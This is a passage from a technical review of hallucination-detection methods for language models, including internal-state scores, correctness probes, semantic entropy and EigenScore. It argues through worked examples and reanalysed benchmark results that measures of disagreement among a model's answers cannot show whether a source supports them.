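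Neither score requires training a classifier, and both could in principle catch an error that the model repeats across samples, because they do not depend on disagreement between samples. The results so far are modest. On a set of factual errors without sources, the Hidden Score had an AUROC of 0.58 with Llama 2 7B and the Attention Score 0.72. On summaries from RAGTruth, where an error means a departure from the source, both scored 0.54 when Llama 2 7B was used to check its own summaries. When it was used to check summaries by four other models, the Hidden Score averaged 0.57 and the Attention Score 0.58.

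The difficulty with sources may arise partly because the Hidden Score's matrix includes the prompt. When a 500-token document precedes a 50-token answer, the document supplies ten of every eleven columns. Most of the score then describes the document, which is the same whether or not the answer is faithful to it.

Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025), in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, tested what these scores respond to. They gave Llama 3.1 8B prepared answers to questions about multiplication, the years of historical events, and how often a word appears in a sequence, then altered the answers in controlled ways. With the largest numerical errors, the Hidden Score reached 0.92 on multiplication and 0.69 on history, but only 0.53 on counting. Of the three tasks, counting is the closest to answering from a source, because the model has to find the answer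 in the prompt.

When Yeats and colleagues mixed the three subjects, the AUROC for the largest errors fell to 0.57. The score varied more between subjects than between right and wrong answers. The AUROC was much higher for answers to a different question (0.94) and answers that stopped early (0.83). For responses that gave several inconsistent answers in a row, it fell to 0.03, so the score almost always ranked the bad response as better. One likely reason is that repeating a sentence adds tokens with similar hidden states, which lowers the average volume.

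They could largely correct for the subject by comparing each answer's score with the scores of six versions in which they changed the number by up to 5. For small errors in the mixed set, this raised the Hidden Score's AUROC to 0.96. But it requires extra passes and a suitable way to alter the answer, which is easy to find for a number but much harder for a sentence in a summary.

Researchers disagree on whether a large or small spread indicates an error. *D2HScore* (Ding, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) measures the average distance of an answer's tokens from their centre and treats a small spread as the sign of hallucination. This gave an AUROC of 0.74 with Llama 3.1 8B on a set of school mathematics problems. The tasks and formula differ from those of LLM-Check, so both findings could be right, but assuming a direction on a new task without labelled examples would be risky.

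Step-by-step reasoning also changes the text used to compute these scores. Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025) found in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* that this reasoning weakened detectors based on internal states, including LLM-Check, more than those based on consistency between answers.

### Counting directions with D-Score

*D-Score* (Raimondi, Evangelista and colleagues, 2026) uses the same token matrix but replaces the log determinant with a count. The D-Score is the number of singular values that are at least 1/τ of the largest, for a chosen τ. For example, if the singular values are 10, 6, 4 and 1 and τ is 3, the cut-off is 3.33 and the D-Score is 3. Doubling every hidden state doubles both the singular values and the cut-off, so the D-Score stays at 3, while the Hidden Score rises from 2.74 to 4.13.

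A model processing a claim that conflicts with what it has learned may represent both the claim and some sign of the conflict. If that sign is strong enough and lies in directions the rest of the text does not use, the count goes up. Raimondi and colleagues prove this for the ideal case in which the two sets of directions are exactly perpendicular. They say the method is not meant to detect errors that the model does not represent internally. They also warn that a long or complicated text can raise the count even if it contains no errors.

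On factual errors, the D-Score had an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.67 across three models, compared with 0.57 to 0.58 for the Hidden Score. On RAGTruth summaries, it had 0.57 to 0.62, compared with 0.52 to 0.55. The D-Score was consistently better, but it is still a weak detector of unsupported summaries.

To test their explanation, the researchers removed the hallucinations that each model failed to recognise when asked directly. AUROC rose from 0.67 to 0.73 with Llama 3 8B, and they concluded that a large part of the misclassification comes from errors the model cannot recognise. The other two models give little support for this, since AUROC rose by only 0.015 with Vicuna 7B and did not rise with Llama 2 7B.

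Neither LLM-Check nor the D-Score trains a classifier, but both still need some labelled data to choose the layer and the threshold, and for the D-Score also τ. *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) chooses the layer and threshold for its version of the Hidden Score on a balanced set of labelled examples. That version also centres the matrix, so the Hidden Score, like EigenScore, is computed differently in different papers. Raimondi and colleagues report the D-Score at whichever layer worked best, so their results are probably somewhat better than a user would get with a layer fixed in advance.

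### Probes trained on right and wrong answers

A correctness probe uses labels much more directly. The entropy probes of Kossen and colleagues learn to predict semantic entropy, whereas a correctness probe learns from answers that someone has marked right or wrong. It takes the hidden state h of the answer's last token at one layer and computes

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

where training sets the weights w and the constant b. In effect, the probe looks for a direction in the hidden states along which right and wrong answers separate.

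Using only one token and one layer keeps the problem manageable. A 50-token answer from a model with 32 layers and 4,096 features per layer produces more than 6.5 million numbers. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026) points out that using all of them would require far more labelled examples to avoid overfitting, and that the count varies with answer length. Models also differ in how many layers and features they have, so a probe built for one model does not readily work on another.

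Aiersilan trained probes on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using 400 labelled answers from each of four datasets. At the best layer, AUROC ranged from 0.90 to 1.00. A small neural network improved AUROC by at most 0.01 over the simple formula above. The best layers for the three natural-language datasets were around the middle of the Llama and Mistral models and somewhat later in Qwen. The probe uses the supplied answer, whereas EigenScore in the same tests did not, so these figures are weak evidence about which method would work better on answers that a model writes itself.

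Figures are also likely to be lower in practice because the benchmarks supplied the answers and each probe was tested on the same dataset it was trained on.

A probe can succeed by learning how the wrong answers in a particular dataset tend to look. The highest scores came from a synthetic set built from only 78 facts, so its 400 items almost certainly include repeats or near-repeats across the training and test data. Kossen and colleagues found that correctness probes did worse than entropy probes on datasets not used in training.

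One of the four datasets, HaluEval, is relevant to answers that must follow a source because its prompts include a passage with the relevant facts. Probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.997 on it. Aiersilan also found that a much simpler signal, how widely the last token spreads its attention in the first layer, reached 0.87 to 0.94. Aiersilan attributes this to attention concentrating on the relevant words when the passage supports the answer. But the first layer has done very little processing, and attention can also spread more widely simply because a text is longer, so a difference in length between right and wrong answers might produce the same result.

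Even if the probes do not depend on such cues, the right answers in HaluEval are normally both true and supported by the passage. A probe could therefore separate them from the wrong ones by detecting truth alone, without comparing the answer with the passage. Testing whether a probe detects truth or support from the passage would require passages that contradict what the model learned in training, such as the clinic's outdated notice.

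## What disagreement among answers can and cannot show about a source

A score that measures only disagreement among a model's answers can detect confabulation, but it does not check whether the source supports those answers. It can flag unsupported answers only to the extent that they are also arbitrary.

### Two notices and one score

Suppose one clinic's notice reads "Saturdays: open from 9" and another's reads "Saturdays: open from 8". Someone gives a model each notice in turn and asks when that clinic opens. The model answers "8" in every sample, relying on its training instead of the notices. The semantic entropy is 0 for both clinics, but only the second notice supports the answer, so no entropy threshold can accept the supported answers and reject the unsupported ones.

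In general terms, let q be the question, d the source and P(a | q, d) the probability that the model gives the answer a. Semantic entropy is a function of this distribution, while support is a relation between a and d. If two sources d₁ and d₂ lead to the same distribution, then

SE(q, d₁) = SE(q, d₂),

even if d₁ supports the answer and d₂ does not. In a test made up entirely of such pairs, every bad answer would have a good counterpart with the same score, and the AUROC would be exactly 0.5. The model does not have to ignore both sources for this to happen. It could read the second notice correctly and override the first, and its answers would still be the same.

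Varied answers also don't show whether the source supports them. The notice with separate July hours supports all of the answers "9", "11", "9", which have an entropy of 0.64. If another notice lists only 9, and the model gives the same three answers because many clinics in its training data open at 11, the entropy is again 0.64, but "11" is unsupported. An entropy threshold would either flag both sets, raising a false alarm over the first, or accept both, missing the error in the second. *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) makes the related criticism that high semantic entropy indicates uncertainty but not its cause.

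*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) points out that models trained to decline unanswerable questions produce refusals with low entropy, just like confident correct answers. If a model is asked ten times for the Saturday hours on a notice and refuses every time, the refusals are correct only if the notice leaves those hours out.

A better formula for measuring disagreement among answers would not help. Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) show in *Verify when Uncertain* that several existing detectors, including semantic entropy and kernel language entropy, are functions of the same matrix, which records how strongly each sampled answer entails each of the others. They then trained a neural network on labelled examples to approximate the best possible function of that matrix. With three models on TriviaQA and SQuAD, the best existing method in each setting came close to the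 network's performance. Their labels marked whether answers were correct. Detecting whether a source supports the answers is subject to a stricter limit, because the matrix does not include the source. If two sources lead to the same answers, the matrix is the same for both, so no function of it can tell whether only one of them supports those answers.

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports that, in tests with a single source, four of five models followed the source at least 94% of the time, even when they were fairly certain of what they had learned in training. But in *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, Yeh and Li (2026) took TriviaQA questions that Gemma 3 27B had failed to answer correctly without a document, added a relevant document, and found that the instruction-tuned version of the model still answered 28% of them wrongly. Some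 of the documents contained only part of the needed information, so not all of these errors were failures to follow the source.

AUROC, however, depends on how bad answers score relative to good ones, not on how many there are. A model might override its source on only 3% of questions, but if it did so in every sampled answer to those questions, a measure of disagreement would miss every case. There is some reason to expect this consistency. *Task Matters* (2025) cites an earlier finding that stronger models were more confident in their own incorrect knowledge than in the supplied context. *LLMs as Implicit Imputers* (2026), which varies how much context a model receives, describes a "biased regime" in which high confidence goes with consistently incorrect answers.

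### Which detectors the argument covers

The argument is exact for semantic entropy, because even the token probabilities in its full version belong to the distribution of answers.

Ten samples can agree, though, even when the underlying distributions differ. The notice that lists 9 might raise the probability of "9" to 5% without "9" appearing in any of the ten samples. Token probabilities can still show that increase. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tested detectors on answers to which models had assigned a probability of at least 0.95. Agreement among samples separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.54 for Mistral 7B and 0.52 for Qwen 8B. The entropy of the final-layer token probabilities did better, at 0.69 and 0.73. A detector that uses token probabilities may therefore pick up a source's weak influence even when all ten samples are identical. But if two sources lead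 to exactly the same probabilities, it fails in the same way as semantic entropy.

Another idea is to sample the answers with and without the source. *A Context-Aware Dual-Metric Framework for Confidence Estimation in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the difference

ΔH = H(answers without the source) − H(answers with the source),

which is large when the source makes the answers much more consistent. (The framework combines this with a separate measure of consistency.) If both entropies are low, the model may not need the source. The paper's example is a question about which coastline Southern California touches, to which the answer is "Pacific" either way.

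The entropy difference, ΔH, does not show whether the source supports the answer. If the model always answers "8", ΔH is 0 whether the notice lists 8 or 9. ΔH is also 0 if adding the notice changes the model's answer from always "8" to always "9", even though the source determined the new answer. Other researchers have proposed axioms for how uncertainty should change when a document is added, and these axioms also account for how the document relates to the answer.

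Comparing the answers would reveal more than comparing their entropies. Farquhar and colleagues suggest extending their method to rephrased questions and counterfactual scenarios, as a form of cross-examination. One could apply this to a source by changing the 9 in the notice to 10 and sampling again. If the answer changes from 9 to 10, the model is following the notice, but if it stays at 8, the model is not. The two-notice argument does not apply here because this test uses more than one source and checks whether the answers follow the change. Choosing which detail to edit is difficult in practice, especially in a long document.

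For EigenScore, the argument is only approximate. The hidden state of an answer's last token depends on everything before it, including the source, so "8" has a different vector under each notice. But ten answers with the same wording share one vector, so the source can then affect the score only through that vector's length ℓ after centring:

EigenScore = (1/10) [ln(10ℓ² + 0.001) + 9 ln 0.001].

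Doubling ℓ raises the score by about 0.14, but nothing in the formula makes ℓ larger when the source contradicts the answer. When the answers vary, the source can also change the angles between their vectors, which gives it more influence on the score, but there is no obvious reason for that change to depend on whether the source supports the answers.

Yeh and Li measured how much documents change the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, rather than of the answer. Relevant documents changed the final layer's hidden state relatively little, even for questions the model could not answer without a document. Random documents changed it much more, and large changes were associated with refusals. Given a random document, the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 27B declined to answer about 98% of TriviaQA questions. A large change therefore seems mainly to indicate an irrelevant document.

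A probe trained on labelled answers might still work, because its input depends on the source. Training could find a direction in the hidden states that reflects use of the source, if one exists, but the labels would have to distinguish whether the source supports an answer from whether the answer is true. *LLM Microscope* (2025), which studies both correctness and context use, trains classifiers on a hidden state from the first token position of the model's reply. Kossen and colleagues' probe, by contrast, is trained to predict semantic entropy, so even a perfect version would give both clinics the same low score.

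### ReDeEP's causal argument

Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) make a similar objection in causal terms in *ReDeEP*. They study cases where the retrieved document is accurate and relevant but the model's answer still departs from it. They argue that existing detectors do not separate the document's influence on the answer from that of the model's parametric knowledge.

They count EigenScore among the methods that use hidden states. In their account, a hidden state is what results when the document acts as a query to the model's stored knowledge. The document therefore affects the hidden state, and it also affects whether the answer is a hallucination. This makes it a confounder, a common cause that can distort the apparent relation between two other things. They put sampling and token-probability methods in a separate group, which mixes the two influences in one score. An entropy of 0 for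 the answer "8" could come from a notice that clearly says 8, or from training data in which most clinics open at 8. (EigenScore also samples answers, so it arguably belongs in both groups.)

This causal argument is looser than the one about two notices. A confounded signal can still predict errors well as long as its relation to them stays the same. That relation may change, for example, when someone tunes a detector on documents that agree with the model's training and then uses it on documents that contradict it. Confounding is a reason to expect a detector to be unreliable across settings, but it does not prove that the detector will fail in any particular setting.

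Sun and colleagues extend the objection to methods that compare the answer with the document, because parametric knowledge influences the answer there too. This seems less convincing, since an answer of "8" conflicts with a notice that gives 9 wherever the answer came from, and a direct comparison can detect the conflict without knowing its cause. Their own detector estimates use of the document and use of parametric knowledge separately, then combines the two. But use of the document doesn't establish faithfulness to it, because a model can draw heavily on a notice and misread it, or ignore the notice and happen to agree with it.

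*Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) separates support from truth more directly. It uses a different model, AlignScore, to estimate whether the retrieved text supports a claim. It then estimates whether the claim is true, with one uncertainty measure for supported claims and another for unsupported ones. For unsupported short answers, the measure is the sum of eigenvalues, which Xue and colleagues list among the methods based on agreement between samples. This design therefore uses disagreement among answers to help estimate whether a claim is true, not whether the retrieved text supports it.

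### The effect of steady errors on AUROC

Suppose a share π of a model's errors are varied, and a detector separates these from good answers with an AUROC of a. Suppose the remaining errors are steady and their scores look just like those of good answers, so that their AUROC is 0.5. The AUROC for all errors together is the weighted average:

AUROC = πa + (1 − π) × 0.5.

With a = 0.9, the overall AUROC is 0.70 if half the errors are varied, and 0.58 if a fifth are.

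The AUROC of 0.5 for steady errors may be slightly too high. A steady error has a discrete semantic entropy of 0, so it can never score higher than a good answer. If 80% of good answers also score 0, a steady error ties with those and scores lower than the other 20%. With each tie counted as half, the AUROC for steady errors is then 0.4.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured the two kinds of error separately, using short questions without a source. They counted an error as steady if all 15 sampled answers meant the same as the answer the model gives with random sampling switched off. Across four models and two datasets, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.88 on varied errors (range 0.82 to 0.92) but only 0.46 on steady ones (range 0.36 to 0.54). The table shows what these averages would imply for different mixtures of errors, next to the simpler illustration.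 Neither column is a measurement of answers that must follow a source.

| Share of errors that are varied (π) | AUROC with 0.9 for varied and 0.5 for steady errors | AUROC with the averages from Tan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| 80% | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 20% | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| 0% | 0.50 | 0.46 |

Probes trained on hidden states reached 0.69 to 0.86 on the same steady errors. They did worse on these than on varied errors, but much better than semantic entropy did on the steady ones, so the hidden states contain some information about correctness that resampling misses.

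Tan and colleagues also compared models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer varied errors, but the number of steady errors stayed about the same or rose slightly, which lowers π. A detector could therefore have a lower AUROC on a better model even if it separated varied errors from good answers just as well.

Adding a source may similarly make a larger share of the remaining errors repeat across answers, if the passages mainly eliminate guesses. When models had the passages, they made too few mistakes for Farquhar and colleagues to study confabulation meaningfully.

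An overall AUROC alone cannot show what share of errors are steady, because the same value could come from a mediocre detector with few steady errors or a good detector with many. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* reports an AUROC of 0.705 for semantic entropy with LLaMA3-8B on SQuAD. If the 12% of hallucinations with ten identical samples were the only steady errors, the formula would give an AUROC of 0.73 for varied errors. If half of all errors were steady, it would give 0.91.

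That paper tests two ways to make the model's wrong answers less steady. One fine-tunes the model on several wordings of each correct answer, and the other trains it to prefer varied sets of answers over repetitive ones. They raised the AUROC on SQuAD to 0.749 and 0.759 respectively. Both methods change the model but not how the score is computed, so the two-notice argument still applies to whatever steady errors remain.

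### Details invented beyond the source

The argument so far shows that a measure of disagreement can miss unsupported answers, but not that it misses most of them. Many unsupported answers may well be arbitrary, especially when a model invents a detail that the source leaves out. Suppose a clinic's notice gives no closing time, but a model's summary gives it as 1. Nothing in the notice favours 1 over 12 or 2, so the model may give a different time when asked again. It should be more consistent about the opening time, which it can copy from the notice. Resampling could then expose the unsupported detail without any direct comparison with the notice.

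Such inventions can make up a large share of errors. *HALoGEN* (2025) examined statements in summaries that the source did not support, including statements that were true. In a sample of 50 from OLMo 7B, a small open model, 46% of the errors were additions from outside the source. In a separate check of 100 statements from several models, only 17 errors were of this kind, 11 of them from OLMo 7B. Invented details may therefore be less common in stronger models, whose errors are more often misstatements of something in the source.

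A misstatement can also be arbitrary if the model is unsure how to read a passage. *Dynamic Attention-Guided Context Decoding for Mitigating Context Faithfulness Hallucinations* (2025) found that, with a context supplied, wrong answers had higher token-level entropy on average than correct ones (0.36 versus 0.29). This is some evidence that uncertainty remains useful for detecting errors when a source is present, although the two groups overlapped a great deal and token-level entropy is not the same as disagreement in meaning.

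Farquhar and colleagues expected that adapting their algorithm would bring similar advances in abstractive summarisation, which means summarising a text in new words. That seems reasonable for arbitrary details, but one of their dataset choices gives a reason for doubt. The second version of SQuAD includes questions that the passage cannot answer, written to induce mistakes. Farquhar and colleagues left these questions out because "they do not in practice cause confabulations to occur". They were explaining their choice of dataset, not reporting an experimental result, but the remark concerns exactly the situation in which a model has to go beyond its source.

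A model can also invent the same detail every time. If most clinics in its training data close at noon on Saturdays, it may add a noon closing time to every summary. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* reports that its entropy signal was inverted for questions about citations, which are a common kind of invented detail. Resampling is probably most useful for names, numbers and dates for which training has not given the model a strong default.

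### An experiment that would decide

An experiment could settle this disagreement about how often unsupported answers vary. Researchers would give a model many questions with sources, and annotators would mark whether each source supports the model's answer, regardless of whether the answer is true. The researchers would then sample each prompt ten times and compare how often supported and unsupported answers change. Resampling would work well, despite the formal argument, if most unsupported answers varied and few supported ones did, but not if both kinds were about equally steady. If its AUROC were 0.9 for varied errors and 0.5 for steady ones, its overall AUROC would be 0.8 when three quarters of the unsupported answers varied and 0.6 when only a quarter did.

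Some sources should contradict what the model learned in training, and others should leave out the requested detail. Researchers would need to report these results separately, because models may consistently override sources but invent missing details at random. The test should also include true answers that the source does not support, so that a detector of false answers is not mistaken for a detector of unsupported ones. It also needs sources that support more than one answer, like the notice with July hours, to measure how often the detector raises a false alarm.

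## What the original tests measured

The main tests of semantic entropy and EigenScore, both published in 2024, measured whether a high score predicts a wrong answer, not whether the source fails to support the answer. Farquhar and colleagues removed the source passages from their questions. Chen and colleagues used two question sets that come with passages and two that do not, but left out every SQuAD question that could not be answered from its passage. Both papers tested models from 2022 and 2023, which are far weaker than today's.

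### Semantic entropy without passages

Farquhar and colleagues took 400 test questions from each of five datasets: TriviaQA, SQuAD, BioASQ (life sciences), NQ-Open (real Google searches) and SVAMP (school arithmetic problems). They put these to six open models, namely three sizes of Llama 2 Chat, two of Falcon Instruct, and Mistral 7B Instruct. The prompt contained the question and a request for a single brief sentence. GPT-4 then graded each answer on whether it meant the same as the dataset's reference answer.

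The table gives the average AUROC over the 30 combinations of dataset and model.

| Score | How it works | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Entropy over the meanings of ten answers | 0.790 |
| P(True) | The model sees its sampled answers and some worked examples, then judges whether its best answer is true | 0.698 |
| Naive entropy | Entropy over the exact wording of the answers | 0.691 |
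| Embedding regression | A probe that learns from answers marked right or wrong | 0.687 |

The probe did even worse when its training questions came from a different dataset. Semantic entropy's AUROC stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across all three model families and from 7 to 70 billion parameters. So these averages do not support the worry that AUROC falls in larger models because more of their errors are consistent across samples.

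Farquhar and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound on how well semantic entropy detects confabulations, because the grading counted every wrong answer, including consistent errors that the method is not meant to catch. That seems right. They also argue that confabulations must be a principal category of error, because semantic entropy beat a probe that could in principle learn to detect other kinds as well. This inference is weaker, because a better probe might have beaten semantic entropy. Theirs had only 400 training questions per dataset and used the final hidden state, whereas Aiersilan's later probes worked best nearer the middle of the model.

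The conclusion is still plausible. If the average AUROCs that Tan and colleagues measured (0.88 for varied errors and 0.46 for steady ones) applied here, an overall AUROC of 0.79 would mean that about 79% of the errors were varied. Those averages come from other models and other questions, so this is only a rough check.

### The missing passages

SQuAD is a reading test in which the answer to each question is in a Wikipedia passage. Farquhar and colleagues withheld the passages from every dataset that had them, "to make the problems more difficult and induce confabulations". They explain that the latest models were right too often with the passages for a meaningful study. Without them, SQuAD tests what the model remembers from training. The figure of 0.790 therefore measures how well semantic entropy finds wrong answers from memory or, for SVAMP, wrong arithmetic.

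With 400 questions, an accurate model makes too few errors for a precise AUROC estimate. If a model gets 95% right, it makes 20 errors, and an AUROC of 0.79 has a margin of error of roughly 0.12 in either direction. If it gets 60% right, it makes 160 errors and the margin is about 0.05. More questions would solve the problem. The development set of SQuAD 1.1, the version used in the tests, has 10,570 questions, so even a 5% error rate would supply more than 500 errors.

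Errors may also have been less rare for some of the six models. When Kossen and colleagues later added passages to TriviaQA, Llama 2 7B still got 22% of the questions wrong, which would be 88 errors in a sample of 400. Some of those passages may have been unhelpful, but retrieval systems also return unhelpful passages.

For answers that must follow a source, the errors that matter are those a model still makes when it has the passage. These errors may well vary less than errors from memory.

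### Claims in biographies

For longer texts, the same paper used biographies that GPT-4 wrote of 21 people. The researchers chose people who had a Wikipedia page but little other coverage, so that the model would have some information about them but not much. They checked the biographies' 150 factual claims by hand and marked 45 as false.

Semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than both an adapted version of P(True) and a prompt asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true. It also did best at picking out the worst claims, but once a system had discarded the most suspicious 20%, P(True) gave slightly better accuracy on the rest. With only 45 false claims, small differences like this one could easily be due to chance.

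The labels record whether a claim is true in the world, but one rule in the procedure could help when answers must follow a source. GPT-4 often declined to answer the follow-up questions, so the researchers set the uncertainty to its maximum whenever more than half of the answers contained a phrase such as "not provided" or "unknown".

Suppose a summary of the clinic's notice adds a closing time of 1 o'clock that the notice does not give. If the prompt for the follow-up questions includes the notice, a careful model will reply "not provided" all three times. Those replies and the original claim have an entropy of 0.56, which the rule raises to the maximum of 1.39. The rule works because it depends on the content of the replies as well as how much they differ. Farquhar and colleagues did not test it with the source in the prompt, and it would not help if the model repeated the invented closing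 time.

### Semantic entropy with a passage

The 2023 tests by Kuhn and colleagues included passages for CoQA but not for TriviaQA. They used about 8,000 questions from each dataset, and the largest OPT model they tested answered 82.3% of the CoQA questions and 50.6% of the TriviaQA questions correctly.

| | CoQA, with passage | TriviaQA, no passage |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.77 | 0.83 |
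| Length-normalised entropy of the wording | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Number of different meanings | 0.66 | 0.79 |

The last row is the most relevant to answers that must follow a source. It counts the different meanings among ten answers, which is about the simplest way to measure disagreement. This count worked nearly as well as semantic entropy on TriviaQA but much less well on CoQA, where the model answers from a passage. Semantic entropy also uses token probabilities, which seem to account for much of the difference. Users who can only count meanings, because the company does not release token probabilities, might therefore lose more detection performance when a passage is present. CoQA also has some longer answers, though, which may be part of the cause.

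Kuhn and colleagues print the CoQA prompt, which consists of the passage, the earlier questions in the conversation with their reference answers, and then the new question. It contains no instruction to prefer the passage to what the model learned in training, although the earlier answers are examples of the kind of reply to give.

### EigenScore's lead on passage questions

Chen and colleagues tested LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and OPT 6.7B on 7,983 questions from CoQA, 5,928 from SQuAD, 3,610 from Natural Questions (a set of Google searches) and 9,960 from TriviaQA. They call CoQA and SQuAD "open-book", which normally means that the model receives the passage along with the question. Their paper does not include the prompts, so readers cannot tell from it whether the models were instructed to rely on the passage.

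They compared EigenScore with four simpler scores. Perplexity measures how improbable the tokens of a single answer are, and an "energy" score uses the model's raw outputs before they become probabilities. Length-normalised entropy averages token improbability over several answers, and lexical similarity measures how many words the answers share. Each cell below gives EigenScore's AUROC, then the best AUROC among the simpler scores.

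| Dataset | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B | OPT 6.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (passage) | 0.815 / 0.749 | 0.838 / 0.774 | 0.817 / 0.728 |
| CoQA (passage) | 0.804 / 0.748 | 0.795 / 0.748 | 0.765 / 0.712 |
| Natural Questions (no passage) | 0.765 / 0.740 | 0.782 / 0.749 | 0.779 / 0.764 |
| TriviaQA (no passage) | 0.827 / 0.836 | 0.830 / 0.847 | 0.803 / 0.826 |

EigenScore led by 0.05 to 0.09 on the two datasets with passages and by 0.02 to 0.03 on Natural Questions, but trailed slightly on TriviaQA. The pattern was the same for Llama 2 7B and Falcon 7B, which the researchers tested only on CoQA and Natural Questions.

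EigenScore's larger lead on SQuAD, where there is a source passage, came from a drop in perplexity's score. With LLaMA 7B, perplexity's AUROC fell from 0.836 on TriviaQA to 0.575 on SQuAD, while EigenScore's went from 0.827 to 0.815. Chen and colleagues attribute perplexity's good result on TriviaQA to the dataset's short answers, which are mostly one or two words long, while those in CoQA and SQuAD are longer. If they are right, the larger lead has more to do with answer length than with the passage, but four datasets are too few to separate the two explanations.

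Feature clipping also accounts for some of EigenScore's lead, because the main results apply it to EigenScore but not to the simpler scores. On CoQA with LLaMA 7B, EigenScore led lexical similarity by 0.056 in the main results, 0.045 when neither used clipping and 0.038 when both did.

The paper's closest test of steady errors uses TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to draw common misconceptions from people and models. EigenScore classified 77% to 81% of answers correctly, depending on how many example questions the prompt contained, compared with 70% to 76% for perplexity. These figures are accuracies, not AUROCs, so they are hard to interpret without knowing how many of the answers were wrong. For example, if 80% were wrong, a detector that flagged every answer would score 80%.

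### The comparison between the two methods

Chen and colleagues compare semantic entropy with EigenScore only in an appendix, using CoQA, where EigenScore performs better on all three models. With LLaMA 7B, the AUROC is 0.71 for EigenScore and 0.65 for semantic entropy when the labels come from sentence similarity, and 0.76 and 0.68 when they come from shared wording.

 

Chen and colleagues copied the semantic entropy figures from a 2023 paper by Duan and colleagues instead of running the method themselves, so semantic entropy and EigenScore may not have scored the same sampled answers. EigenScore's AUROC with LLaMA 7B is 0.09 lower in the appendix than in the main results under the sentence-similarity labels. The appendix used five samples instead of ten for the LLaMA models, which may explain part of the drop, but the AUROC with OPT 6.7B also fell by 0.05 with ten samples in both places.

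The comparison also predates the 2024 version of semantic entropy, so the copied figures may be affected by bugs that Farquhar and colleagues later fixed. Their 2024 paper did not test EigenScore. These papers do not establish which method is better, with or without a source.

### Labels from a reference answer

Chen and colleagues marked an answer as right if it was similar enough to the reference answer. They labelled answers once by comparing sentence embeddings and once by requiring a ROUGE-L score above 0.5. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, then combines the share of each text that this sequence covers into one score.

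Neither measure uses the passage. Suppose the reference answer for the clinic is "open from 9" and the model's answer is "open from 8". Two of the three words match, so ROUGE-L is 0.67 and the answer counts as correct despite the wrong time. If the reference is just "9" and the model's answer is "It opens at 9 on Saturdays", ROUGE-L is 0.29 and the answer is marked wrong even though the time is right. Later work found that using ROUGE to label answers as correct or incorrect inflates detectors' scores.

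The threshold matters a good deal. On CoQA with LLaMA 7B, raising the ROUGE-L threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 increased EigenScore's AUROC from 0.764 to 0.835 and its lead over lexical similarity from 0.006 to 0.042. Kuhn and colleagues, who used 0.3 as their standard, saw the opposite trend. Semantic entropy's AUROC on CoQA fell from 0.77 to 0.67 when they required an exact match. On TriviaQA, where answers are short, the same change made no difference. AUROCs from the two papers are therefore not comparable, even on the same dataset.

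Despite these faults, the SQuAD labels carry some information about whether the passage supports an answer. The reference answer comes from the passage, so the passage normally supports answers that match the reference but not those that contradict it. EigenScore's 0.815 is reasonable evidence that it can detect many wrong short answers when a model has a passage to read.

The labels can't distinguish whether an answer is supported by the passage from whether it is true. SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, which language models also see in training, so the passage and the model's memory will usually agree. A model that answered from memory would get the same marks as one that read the passage. The test contains few cases like the clinic's outdated notice, where the passage and the model's memory disagree and the model might repeat the remembered answer in every sample.

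### The questions left out

SQuAD also includes questions that the source passage doesn't answer, and both papers excluded them. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, added these questions because systems could do well on the original dataset by picking a phrase that looked relevant, without checking whether the passage supported it as an answer.

For SQuAD 2.0, paid workers wrote questions that a passage didn't answer, though it contained a tempting wrong answer. One passage mentions a 1937 treaty against hunting certain whales, without naming it, and then the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The question is "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?", and the tempting answer is the Bald Eagle Protection Act. The right response is to say that the passage doesn't give the name. A strong system of the time scored 86 out of 100 on the original SQuAD and 66 on SQuAD 2.0.

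Chen and colleagues started from the development set of the new version, which has 11,873 questions, and removed the 5,945 marked as impossible to answer. These make up half of the set, and any answer to them taken from the passage is unsupported. Farquhar and colleagues used the original version, which has no such questions. They also withheld the passages, so they could not have used the unanswerable questions, which are unanswerable only in the sense that the passage does not contain the answer.

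The 2018 results give some support to Farquhar and colleagues' view that these questions do not cause confabulations in practice. When systems or people wrongly answered one of these questions, about half of their answers were exactly the tempting one. Those answers came from different systems and people, not from repeated samples of one model, but a phrase that misleads so many of them could well mislead the same model ten times. Ten answers of "Bald Eagle Protection Act" would have a semantic entropy of 0, and so would ten correct replies that the passage does not name the treaty.

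## Later re-measurements on short questions

The original tests of EigenScore marked an answer as right when it resembled a reference answer closely enough. In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) repeated such tests but used a language model to judge the answers. EigenScore lost much of its apparent accuracy, while semantic entropy lost less. Other studies have since tested the detectors on common misconceptions, on answers that follow step-by-step reasoning and, in June 2026, on 17 datasets using a single protocol.

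### Labels from a judge

Janiak and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on questions from NQ-Open, TriviaQA and SQuAD. As in the 2024 tests of semantic entropy, the models received no passages. The researchers sampled ten answers at temperature 1 for the detectors and one more at temperature 0.1 for grading. They graded that answer in two ways. The first counted any answer with a ROUGE-L score below 0.3 as wrong. In the second, GPT-4o mini was given the question and the reference answer and labelled the model's answer "correct", "incorrect" or "refuse", with refusals also counted as wrong.

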